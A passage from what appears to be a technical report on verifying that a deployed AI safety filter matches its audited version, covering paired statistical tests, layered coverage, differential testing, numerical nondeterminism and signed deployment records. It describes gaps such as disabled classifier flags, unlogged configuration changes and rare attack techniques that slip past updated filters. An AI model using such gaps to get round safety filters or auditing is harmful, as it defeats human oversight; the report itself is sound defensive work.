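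The auditor can usually manage with far fewer inputs by giving both versions the same ones. Some inputs are harder than others, and with separate samples one version may get more of the hard ones. With shared inputs, the auditor can ignore those on which the versions agree and count how many of the rest are new misses and how many are new blocks. If the miss rate is the same, each change is equally likely to be either. Six changes would then all go the same way about 3% of the time (2 in 64), which is below the 5% limit. If 1% of inputs have become new misses and nothing else has changed, 800 inputs will contain eight new misses on average, and at least six about 81% of the time.

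The saving depends on how much the versions' failures overlap. The table uses the paired-comparison formula from Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. In every row, the miss rate rises from 2% to 3%.

| How the decisions changed | Newly missed | Newly blocked | Harmful inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change is a new miss | 1% | 0% | about 780 |
| The versions share some of their misses | 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |
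| The versions share none of their misses | 3% | 2% | about 3,900 |

In the last row both versions still judge the same inputs, so the auditor has to collect 3,900 harmful inputs instead of 7,600. Real models tend to fail on many of the same inputs. Across 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired design. A common shortcut for adapting unpaired calculators to paired data gives only about half the required number of inputs, so an auditor who relies on it will often miss the change.

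All these figures assume that the inputs are independent draws from one population, both versions follow the same policy on what to block, and each version always makes the same decision on the same input. Auditors often break the first assumption by rewording a few requests many times. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of each test question and treated each group of six as one unit, because answers to paraphrases tend to be correlated. If an auditor makes 600 inputs from 100 requests and finds no disagreement, 3/*n* gives a limit of 0.5%. But if all six wordings of a request always get the same decision, the auditor has only 100 independent inputs, and the limit is 3%.

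The third assumption often fails for filters built on language models. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a model twice with the same settings, including the one meant to remove randomness, and the scores changed on 1.3% of the questions. Changes to the hardware or serving software that should make no difference altered the scores on up to 2.8%. These differences come from rounding, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. Two runs of a filter with this much noise would appear to disagree by more than the 1% in the example above. Auditors should therefore run the audited version twice and compare the results before comparing it with anything else, as Kaplan did with the models in that study. Kübler and colleagues scored written answers, in which a small numerical difference can grow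 as the model writes, so a classifier that computes a single score should be steadier than a filter that writes out its reasoning before deciding.

### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

A provider may report that it compared the new filter with the audited one and found no statistically significant difference. This could mean that the versions are nearly the same or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that conventional significance tests can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it.

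Suppose the provider runs 300 harmful inputs through both versions and finds three new misses and no new blocks. By the coin-toss calculation, three changes would all go in the same direction 25% of the time by chance, so the difference isn't significant. But the miss rate may have risen by as much as 2.6 percentage points, the 95% upper limit for three new misses in 300. If the provider instead finds three new misses and no new blocks in 3,000 inputs, the significance result is the same, but the upper limit falls to 0.26 points. Only the larger test rules out a rise of half a point.

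To show that the versions are close enough, the provider must first choose a margin and then show that any difference lies within it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which uses one test to rule out a difference above the upper margin and another to rule out a difference below the lower one. Equivalently, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margins. For a filter's miss rate, usually only the upper margin matters, because blocking more harmful requests is an improvement. Testing against that margin alone is called a non-inferiority test.

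The two ways of deciding can give very different results. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a model update evaluated on 32 slices of data with 512 examples each. The limit was a drop of 2 percentage points per slice, and one slice had dropped by 2.2. A rule that released the update unless it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence on every slice that any drop was within the limit released it in 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues set the drop just past the limit, where it is hardest to detect, so the first figure is close to the worst case. They also calculate results for a drop of 20 points when only 5 are allowed and the standard error is 10 points. The first rule would still release that update 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1%.

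The first rule is easier to pass when results are uncertain, so a provider that tests less is more likely to report "no difference found". Under the second rule, too small a test can prevent a provider from replacing its old model. In Zhang and colleagues' trials on real data, which used classifiers of handwritten digits, every run kept the old model because the tests were too small to certify the new one. For a safety filter, this may leave a known vulnerability unfixed. It seems better to let the provider deploy an urgent fix but stop it from citing the old audit until it has shown non-inferiority.

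Choosing the margin is a judgment about harm and can't be settled by statistics. Even a margin of one percentage point lets the changed filter miss up to 50% more harmful answers if the audited version missed 2%. The provider must also choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any result.

Small permitted losses can add up. If a provider compares each version with the previous one and lets the miss rate rise by one percentage point each time, ten updates could raise it from 2% to 12% without any test failing. Comparing every new version with the audited one limits the total loss, because the margin then applies to the whole change since the audit. Balachandran addresses a related problem, that each additional test is another chance of a false certificate, by dividing one fixed allowance for error among all the updates. This keeps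 each certificate trustworthy but does not limit the total loss.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) extends non-inferiority testing to data without labels. It estimates how likely the classifier is to be right on each input and tests whether the average is lower on users' data than on the test data by more than the allowed margin. This could warn a provider that traffic has changed even though the filter hasn't. But it depends on accurate estimates, and a filter may well be highly confident when it wrongly allows a new kind of attack.

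### Layers and coverage

When a filter has several stages, the effect of changing one depends on how the stages connect. In a two-tier filter like GPT-5.5's, if the first stage catches 99% of harmful inputs and the second blocks 98% of those, the system blocks 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.0%, and misses about 3%. If the first stage's rate falls four points to 95%, the system blocks 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, and misses 6.9%, more than twice as many as before.

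Incomplete coverage reduces the share blocked further. The second stage blocks 98% of what it sees in every row below.

| First stage catches | Coverage | Harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 100% | 6.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 12.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 16.2% |

Losing a tenth of the coverage raises the miss rate more here than using the weaker classifier does. At zero coverage, as on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026, the miss rate is 100% however good the classifiers are.

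The multiplication assumes that the second stage still blocks 98% of what reaches it after the first stage changes. This may be false, because the new first stage passes on a different mix of requests. An auditor who knows each stage's miss rate on all harmful inputs can bound the system's miss rate without that assumption. If the first stage would miss 5% of harmful inputs and the second 2%, the system misses between 5% and 7%. The rate is 5% if the first stage misses every input that the second would miss, and 7% if there are no inputs that both would miss.

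Some systems let either of two filters block a message, so a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. If the filters miss 5% and 2% of harmful requests, multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%, but this is correct only if the filters fail independently. If the second filter misses only requests that the first also misses, the combined miss rate is 2%, twenty times as high.

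Karne's results suggest that shared failures are common. Of 21 pairs formed from seven filters, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. Karne then tested the filters on 344 harmful requests whose wording determined whether the model would answer them. The best single filter missed 153 and the best pair missed 108, but the pair also raised more false alarms. When Karne loosened the single filter to match the pair's false-alarm rate, it missed 116, only eight more than the pair. All seven filters judged the user's request, from either its text or the model's internal activations. A filter that reads the model's answer may fail on different cases, which is a good reason to measure the combined system instead of multiplying published figures.

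### Attackers choose their inputs

If the changed filter rarely disagrees with the audited one, the audited miss rate can still apply, because a miss rate is an average. A red-teaming result, such as Trajectory Labs' failure to find a universal jailbreak in 74 hours, isn't an average, so it may not hold even when the two filters rarely disagree.

Suppose the audited and deployed versions disagree on one in 10,000 harmful test inputs, each time because the deployed version fails to recognise a certain rare technique. The average miss rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. An attacker who discovers the technique will use it for every request, and all of them will get through. The bound still holds for the test inputs, but it doesn't cover the attacker's requests, on which the two versions always disagree.

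Even a large random sample can miss disagreements between the audited and deployed versions that attackers could exploit. If the two versions agree on all 30,000 harmful inputs in a sample, they could still disagree on one in 10,000, and attackers need only one technique that works. Attackers also search deliberately, and the requests they end up with often score close to the threshold, where rounding can change the decision. The two versions may therefore disagree much more often on successful and nearly successful attacks than on an ordinary harmful test set. The deployed version will block some attacks that used to work and let through some that used to fail.

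An audit's claims about resistance to attack still hold if the new version makes the same decision as the old one on every possible input, or at least blocks everything the old one blocked, since attackers then gain no new way through. Comparing the versions on sampled inputs can't establish either condition, however large the sample. The provider needs other evidence, such as a proof about the change or confirmation that the two versions are identical. Without such evidence, red-teamers need to search for attacks again.

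### Changes that engineers can argue are safe

Repeating weeks of expert red-teaming after every edit would be impractical, and for some changes engineers can tell without it that the change won't make the filter miss more attacks. If the provider lowers a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, everything the filter used to block still scores above the threshold, so the miss rate can't rise and an attack that failed before will fail again. The same argument works for adding a second filter that can block messages but can't overrule the first. Both changes cause more false alarms, and the argument assumes that the extra work doesn't cause timeouts that let messages through unscreened.

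A similar argument can cover some changes to the classifier itself. Suppose engineers can prove that a compressed classifier's score never differs from the original's by more than 0.01. They can then lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.49, and the compressed version will block everything the original blocked. Testing can't replace the proof, because an attacker might find an input with a larger difference than any measured on a million test inputs. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning in a statistical setting, where they note that the smallest and largest values in a sample are not automatically valid limits for the population. For a large neural network, the limits that engineers can prove for every input are usually far wider than the differences they measure.

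The argument that audit results still hold is much weaker when it rests on the kind of change, because an engineer could easily label two updates "minor efficiency change" even though they affect accuracy very differently. Among the updates Balachandran tested, quantizing the last layer of a classifier to 8 or 4 bits had a median effect of zero on accuracy. Halving the rank of the same layer, which compresses it by keeping only the main patterns in its weights, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points.

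Changing a filter's settings can also expose differences that earlier comparisons missed. Kaplan trained copies of a small chat model that reasons before answering, using medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful content, and then tested them on unrelated questions. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. The model was not a safety filter, but some filters also reason before they decide, and a provider may shorten that reasoning to save money. A comparison made with full reasoning would be weak evidence about how the filter behaves with shortened reasoning.

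Even when an argument about a method is correct, the software may carry out the method incorrectly. Kübler and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57% to 18% when its weights were quantized to 4 bits. When they ran some checks on the same file in different software, the loss was much smaller, which pointed to a bug in the first program. An engineer could have been right that 4-bit quantization does little harm to this model and still have deployed a version that got most of the test wrong.

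## How do software engineers check production code against a reference?

Engineers usually find bugs like that one by comparing the production program with a reference implementation, a version they treat as the standard for correct behaviour. The reference can be slow because no customer waits for it. They keep it short and readable so that reviewers can check it line by line, then use it to test the production program, which is faster but too long and intricate to check that way.

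Amazon checks Cedar, which does a job much like a safety filter's, against a reference version. Developers use Cedar to write rules about who may do what in an application, and its engine allows or denies each request under those rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a production engine in the programming language Rust and a reference in Lean, a language that also lets people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The code that decides whether to allow a request is 897 lines long in Lean and 4,877 in Rust. The team proved several facts about the Lean version, including that it denies any request that no rule permits. Those proofs don't cover the Rust version, so the team also runs both versions on millions of random inputs and compares the results.

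### Which version counts as correct

When the two versions disagree, engineers need an authority for deciding which is right. In cryptography, that authority is a published standard. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) copied the text of several standards into Lean, line by line where they could, so that a reviewer can read the two side by side. They also ran the copy on official test cases to catch transcription mistakes.

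Cedar had no outside standard, and its reference was sometimes wrong. In one case the Lean version rejected a valid internet address that the Rust version accepted. In another, the two versions measured the length of a piece of text differently, and the team removed the feature after concluding that it confused users.

Sometimes engineers use the old program's behaviour as the reference. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) gives the example of a company replacing an old compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Customers depend on how the old compiler behaves, so engineers should flag every result that differs, even if the new one is correct.

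An auditor who wants to know whether old findings still hold is in much the same position. The audited filter is the reference, errors included, because the audit measured those errors. If the new version blocks a harmful request that the audited version missed, users are safer, but the auditor's list of known misses is out of date. A provider deciding whether the new filter is good has to compare it with the written policy instead, because a filter could match the audited version exactly and still repeat all its mistakes.

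### Fixed inputs with known answers

In a conformance test, engineers give a program fixed inputs and compare its outputs with answers they already know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a Canadian agency have tested cryptographic software this way since 1995. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes the steps. The tester first declares what the software supports, such as the message lengths it can process. NIST's server then generates matching inputs, the software computes the outputs, and the server checks them. Only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate. Each implementation that passes gets a public entry listing the vendor, the implementation, the date and the environment it ran in.

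NIST can require a perfect match because the standard specifies every bit of the correct output. Its test for Skipjack, an older cipher, includes a run of 10,000 iterations, long enough for a small error to show. But NIST never receives the software itself and can't tell from the outputs alone which program computed them, so the certificate depends on the laboratory's honesty and care. Approval of a complete cryptographic product involves further checks.

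A filter provider can build a similar test by saving a few thousand messages with the audited version's score and decision for each, and rerunning them after every change. The test takes little effort and would catch a fault as large as the quantization bug that Kübler and colleagues found. Passing it is weak evidence about how the filter handles other messages. If the engineers can see the saved messages, they may also adjust the new version until it passes, so an auditor has reason to keep some of the messages private.

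### Comparing programs on new inputs

Computers can produce millions of test inputs, but checking the results requires knowing the right output for each one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) calls the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the test oracle problem. Differential testing avoids much of this problem because engineers feed the same input to two or more comparable programs and investigate only when the results differ. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input.

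McKeeman's team at Digital Equipment Corporation used differential testing on C compilers and found new bugs every day, most of them in the competing compilers used for comparison. The quality of the inputs mattered greatly. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first checks, so the team worked up through seven levels of input, ending with valid programs built to resemble real ones. Cedar's developers had a similar problem with one of their generators, in which 35.5% of the rule conditions were just "true" or "false" and exercised almost none of the interesting code. They wrote another generator that cut this to 9.7%.

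Random text would test a safety filter just as poorly, since two very different filters would both let nearly all of it through. Rewordings of known attacks, and harmless requests that resemble them, are much more likely to expose a difference.

McKeeman also counts settings files and command-line options as inputs. When his team began generating compiler options at random, the first test revealed a compiler that couldn't process its own supporting files. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers on its human-feedback platforms was an input of this kind, so a test that varied only the messages would not have tested it.

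Disselkoen and colleagues credit random testing with finding 21 bugs in Cedar, but they also list nine that it missed. Comparing the two versions revealed ten of the 21, and checking general properties, such as whether a rule stays the same after the software prints it and reads it back, revealed the rest. The missed bugs included a mistake in how the Rust version checked membership in a group, because the generators had never produced an input that triggered it.

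A proof can cover every input. In 2024 Disselkoen and colleagues judged that tools for proving Rust code correct, including Aeneas, weren't ready for the job. By September 2026 Ho and colleagues had used an extended version of Aeneas to prove that 16,700 lines of Rust match their specifications. Some of that code was already in Microsoft's cryptographic library, and some was experimental. AI agents wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so nobody had to trust the agents. Early in the project, proving one part of one algorithm took about six months, but an agent can now prove a whole additional algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. People still have to check about 2,800 lines of specifications and hardware descriptions, and to trust the compiler and the translation tools.

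Nobody can write such a specification for what a classifier should label as harmful, but much of a safety filter is ordinary software with exact rules, such as "every request from outside the company goes through the classifiers." Engineers could write the routing and exemptions as a short reference, much as Cedar's developers did, and then test or prove that the production system follows it. Such a check would have exposed Anthropic's misapplied flag if the reference had specified which traffic could carry it.

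### Checking generated code against its model

Carmakers face a problem much like that of a provider who compresses a classifier. Engineers often design a brake or gearbox controller as a diagram that they can simulate, and a tool then turns the diagram into code for the car's processor. In back-to-back testing, they run the same tests on the simulation and the generated code. MathWorks' *Evaluate Status of Back-to-Back Testing for Software Units* notes that ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, recommends this comparison. Reactive Systems' *Reactis for ISO 26262 Safety Compliance* locates the recommendation in sub-clauses 9.4.2 and 10.4.2 of Part 6 of the standard.

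*Get Confidence In Generated Code* (Sexton, 2014) describes how to check generated code against the model it came from. Engineers use the model to derive tests that exercise as much of the code as possible, run them on both the model and the code, compare the results, and measure how much of the code the tests reached. They set small tolerances beforehand, because harmless rounding differences would otherwise cause so many mismatches that people stop taking the results seriously. The right tolerance depends on the arithmetic. MathWorks' *Numerical Consistency of Model and Generated Code Simulation Results* requires every bit to match when the program uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places. With floating-point numbers, which keep a set number of significant digits, results may differ by up to an amount the user specifies.

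Engineers can test code quickly and conveniently on their own computers, but only a test on the car's processor, or one like it, also covers the final translation into that processor's instructions. Sexton expected few defects in the code generators themselves and worried more about how engineers configure them. However, *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) cites earlier work in which differential testing found 11 new bugs in code generation for Simulink, a widely used modelling tool.

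For a safety filter, the full-precision classifier corresponds to the model, and the compressed classifier to the generated code. The provider should compare the two on the hardware and software that serve users. As in cars, a close match shows only that the compressed classifier behaves like the original, which may itself miss some kinds of attack.

### Running the new version beside the old one

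Test files never include everything users send, so teams can also test a new version on live traffic in what engineers call a shadow run. The service sends each message to both versions, applies only the old version's decision, and logs cases where their decisions differ. Engineers can see how the new version performs at peak traffic without exposing users to its faults.

Shadow runs work well for finding new false alarms but less well for showing what would happen if the new version were deployed. Suppose the new version would have blocked the second message of a conversation that the old version allowed to continue for twenty more messages. The log then contains twenty verdicts on messages that would never have existed, and it lacks the reworded requests that users would have sent after being refused.

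In a two-tier filter, engineers have to run the second tier on whatever the new first tier flags, or they won't learn what the whole system would have blocked. If they copy only the traffic that reaches the old filter, the comparison leaves out traffic that skips the old filter.

Some safety systems run two programs permanently and act when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. The crew could land without the system. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. While checking a new version of its filter, a provider could block anything that either the old or the new version would block. This couldn't raise the miss rate, but it would add false alarms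 and the cost of running two filters.

### When separate programs make the same mistakes

Both examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which Knight and Leveson tested an assumption behind such systems, that programs written separately will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at two American universities and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its answers with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per test, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

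Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and even the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

| Result over one million tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Programs with no failures | 6 of 27 |
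| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 |
| The same, expected if failures were independent | about 126 |

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Some students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact mathematics, but the computer's rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. The shared faults the researchers examined appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

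The experiment covered one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. The researchers caution that the result may not extend to other software. They conclude that using multiple versions may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But if one AI model writes both the reference and the production code, the two will probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

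Comparing two programs can catch an error even when both are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. Knight and Leveson's programs each produced 241 results per test, so their wrong answers had some chance of differing. A safety filter makes one of only two decisions, so two filters that are both wrong about a message always agree, and comparing them can't catch the error. Agreement between filters is poor evidence that either is right, especially if one was trained on the other's outputs.

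Shared errors matter much less to an auditor who only wants to know whether an old miss rate still applies, because the rate can change only if the two versions disagree.

### What changes for a learned classifier

A learned classifier has no complete specification. The provider's policy may prohibit "meaningful help" with a weapon, but no formula converts that phrase into the correct score for a given message. In practice, the reference has to be the audited classifier, together with its scores on a set of inputs. When a decision changes, people have to read the input to judge whether the new decision is better or worse.

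The classifier also depends on the software that prepares its input. Before a message reaches the classifier, the system may remove formatting, add earlier parts of the conversation, cut the text to a maximum length, and convert it into tokens (the numbered fragments of text that a language model reads). The training system does this too, often with different code. Suppose engineers trained a classifier on complete answers, but the production system sends it pieces of 500 tokens so that users don't have to wait for the full answer. An answer whose pieces look harmless separately but together give dangerous instructions would score high in training and low in production, even though the classifier file is the same in both.

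To find this fault, engineers need to send the same raw message through both systems and compare the tokens that reach the classifier. Tokens are whole numbers, so here the engineers can require an exact match. They would miss the fault if they fed both versions the same prepared text, because the difference arises earlier.

The scores, however, depend on the order of the additions because of rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

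Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order changes between one request and the next. A server processes several users' messages together in a batch, and its size depends on how busy the server is. To stay fast, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users can't see or control who else is using the service, so the variation looks random to them.

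The AI company measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It set the model to always choose the most probable next token, which in theory should produce the same answer every time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

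Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two modified versions. A provider might accept the slowdown for a filter, which is often much smaller than the model it protects. The fix doesn't guarantee identical results on different hardware or with a new release of the software.

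Training and serving software can also compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In another of the company's experiments, this mismatch caused a training run to collapse partway through unless the engineers corrected for it.

Batch size could affect an audit. An auditor's test endpoint may be nearly idle and process messages one at a time, while the public service processes them in large batches. The filter may then block a borderline message on one and allow it on the other.

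### Setting a tolerance

Suppose a filter blocks messages at a score of 0.5, and a harmful message scores 0.501 on the audited version and 0.499 on the deployed version. The difference of 0.002 is probably rounding, yet the deployed version lets the message through. Another message might score 0.930 on the audited version and 0.890 on the deployed version. Both versions block it, but a difference of 0.040 is too large for rounding and suggests that something else has changed. Engineers therefore need a tolerance on scores to find faults in the software, and a separate limit on how often decisions change to control the effect on users.

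To set the tolerance, engineers can run the audited version several times at different batch sizes and measure how much its outputs differ between runs. If the largest difference is 0.003, a tolerance of 0.005 leaves a little room. The table shows this tolerance applied to four harmful messages.

| Audited score | Deployed score | Within 0.005? | Decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
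| 0.501 | 0.499 | Yes | Newly missed | Rounding |
| 0.498 | 0.502 | Yes | Newly blocked | Rounding |
| 0.930 | 0.890 | No | Unchanged | A fault that hasn't yet changed a decision |
| 0.620 | 0.310 | No | Newly missed | A serious fault or a different classifier |

If every score stays within the tolerance, a message can become a new miss only if its audited score was at least 0.5 and below 0.505. Engineers can count the messages in that band before they run the deployed version. In the hypothetical filter described earlier, 70 of 1,000 harmful inputs scored between 0.5 and 0.8. If those scores are spread evenly, about one input in 1,000 falls in the band. With a tolerance of 0.05, the band would hold about 12, enough to raise the miss rate from 5% to 6.2%.

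The provider might then allow at most two new misses per 1,000 harmful inputs, and none with an audited score of 0.505 or more, because rounding can't explain those. The number of inputs the test needs depends on the disagreement rate the provider wants to rule out. The provider also needs to count newly blocked messages separately, because if it subtracted them from the new misses, ten improvements could cancel out ten serious new failures.

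Comparing scores can miss a fault when the scores are near 0 or 1. A rise from 0.9990 to 0.9999 is well within the tolerance, but many classifiers compute the score from an unbounded number, the log-odds, which here rises from about 6.9 to 9.2. Rounding seldom causes a change that large. Since most messages score near 0 or 1, engineers who also compare the log-odds are more likely to notice that they are running the wrong classifier.

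The provider can make these comparisons only if it can still run the audited version, with its configuration and serving software, or has saved that version's scores on the test inputs. Otherwise, it can measure how well the new filter performs, but it can't tell which decisions have changed.

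## Can records show that the tested version is the one running?

Comparing two versions of a filter can take thousands of test inputs, but a provider can skip the comparison if its records show nothing has changed since the audit. Courts use the term chain of custody for records of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. For a safety filter, it means records that let an outsider connect the version tested with the version running. Software companies already have most of the tools for keeping such records, but two studies from 2026 found no AI provider whose public documents let an outsider make that connection.

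### What a complete record contains

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) counts any component that may materially affect the tested behaviour as part of a system's configuration. A safety filter's configuration therefore includes much more than the classifier.

| Part of the record | What it should identify | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
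| Classifier | The exact weights file and the software that prepares its input | A compressed copy replaces the original |
| Thresholds | The value for each category and product | The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Prompts and policies | The full text given to any language model in the filter | A rewritten paragraph permits a kind of laboratory advice |
| Routing and exemptions | The rules that decide which requests skip the filter | A new product connects directly to the model |
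| Serving software | The program, its numerical precision, and what it does when the classifier is slow | An update lets messages through after a timeout |
| Traffic and dates | Which products and accounts had this configuration, and when | Half the accounts are still on the old version |

Release files don't contain the dates a release ran or the traffic it screened, so the provider knows these only if it records what its servers do. With a complete record, it could state, for example, that from 3 March to 19 April, release 41 screened all traffic from the public API and 90% of traffic from the mobile app, while release 42 screened the other 10% of app traffic.

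### From a finished release to a running server

The chain starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If an auditor records the hash of the weights, anyone who later has a set of weights can check whether they are the ones audited. The hash doesn't show how much two files differ, because a harmless rounding change alters it as thoroughly as replacing the whole classifier.

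A release has many files, so the developer hashes each one and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this, which can cover weights, configuration files and tokenizers together. If an engineer raises the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the hash of the settings file changes but the hash of the weights does not, so checking the release against the signed list reveals the change only if the list includes the settings file.

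The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing more than file hashes. A developer can sign a provenance record, which states the process and inputs that produced a file, and a tester can sign a test result. The auditor of the hypothetical filter described earlier could sign a statement that the release with a certain hash missed 50 of 1,000 harmful inputs. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false.

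Provenance records are most useful when the audited and deployed files differ for a known reason. For example, if the provider compresses the audited classifier to 8-bit weights, the two files' hashes won't match. A signed record that a specific tool made the 8-bit file from the audited weights would explain the mismatch. The auditor would still have to compare the two versions to learn how many decisions changed.

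The provider also needs a check that stops unrecorded versions from going live. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes one for Borg, the system that runs Google's services. It ensures that people have reviewed and approved production software before deployment, and it covers configuration as well as code (Google, 2019). In one of Google's examples, a program must come from the central build system, pass a vulnerability scan and have the testers' sign-off, so an attacker who takes over the scanner still has to meet the other two requirements. Google launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week on Borg, which suggests that such checks are practical for a large AI service.

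A filter provider could make the audit one of the required sign-offs. The check would then refuse any release whose hash the auditor hadn't approved, unless an authorised person made a recorded exception for an urgent fix. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a similar gate for AI models. It allows, quarantines or blocks each release and records the decision. They outline how to evaluate the gate but report no results yet.

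Approval before deployment shows which version is allowed to run, but a different version may be running. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking signatures again just before a server loads the model into memory, because someone could have altered the files since approval. If the server logs the time and hashes for each check, the provider has a history of what the server loaded.

An auditor needs some assurance that nobody has edited this log. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. The provider could still rewrite the whole log, but the auditor would notice if it received the newest hash every day. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* explains that the signing service Sigstore keeps a public log that people can only add to. That log records signings, but not which servers loaded the signed files.

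The design of some filters would already make such a log easy to keep. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a production filter whose components nobody can change after release. Several versions run side by side, and a central program sends each customer's requests to the right one. Since that program already selects the version for each request, recording which one it selected would take little extra work.

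### When the hashes match but the filter is off

These checks might not have exposed the flag that switched off the biological classifiers on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. The classifier files could have matched their signed hashes for all eleven months, because the flag wasn't part of them. Even a record of the routing rules might have looked correct if the rule was to skip the classifiers whenever the flag was present and nobody had recorded which platforms set it.

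DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, now offers a setting with a similar effect. According to its *Change Log*, since 13 November 2026 developers have been able to turn on a safety review of a model's inputs and outputs by setting a parameter in their requests. DeepSeek tells developers who serve the public to enable it. Two apps can therefore use the same model on the same day, and every hash will be identical even if only one app has the review turned on.

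To cover settings like these, the provider has to record which filter release screened each response, or that none did. Comparing these records with the total number of responses shows what share was screened. The total should come from a separate system, such as billing, because a setting that turns off the filter may also turn off its logging, as Anthropic's flag did.

Settings can also change after the program has started. Many services read their thresholds from a central store every few minutes so that engineers can adjust them without a restart. A server that loaded a threshold of 0.5 on Monday may be using 0.8 on Tuesday. A log of what it loaded at startup would still show 0.5, so the provider has to log later edits too.

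All these records come from the provider. An auditor can check them against billing data and ask staff about discrepancies, which should uncover most honest mistakes. A provider determined to deceive could still run one program and log another, unless the hardware itself confirms what it loaded.

### Names that stay the same while the model changes

Outsiders seldom see hashes, so they have to rely on model names. AI services distinguish between snapshots, which are meant to stay fixed, and aliases, which the provider can point to a new model at any time. Git, a system for tracking changes to code, has a similar distinction. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents and always refers to the same code, while a branch name moves to newer code as people add it.

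DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive releases between May 2024 and December 2025. DeepSeek moved it to V3.1-Terminus on 22 September 2025 and to V3.2-Exp a week later. An auditor who tested deepseek-chat from 20 to 30 September would have tested three models under one name. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would retire the name in July, but it still reuses newer names. It now routes requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, and on 17 October it moved deepseek-flash to an updated model.

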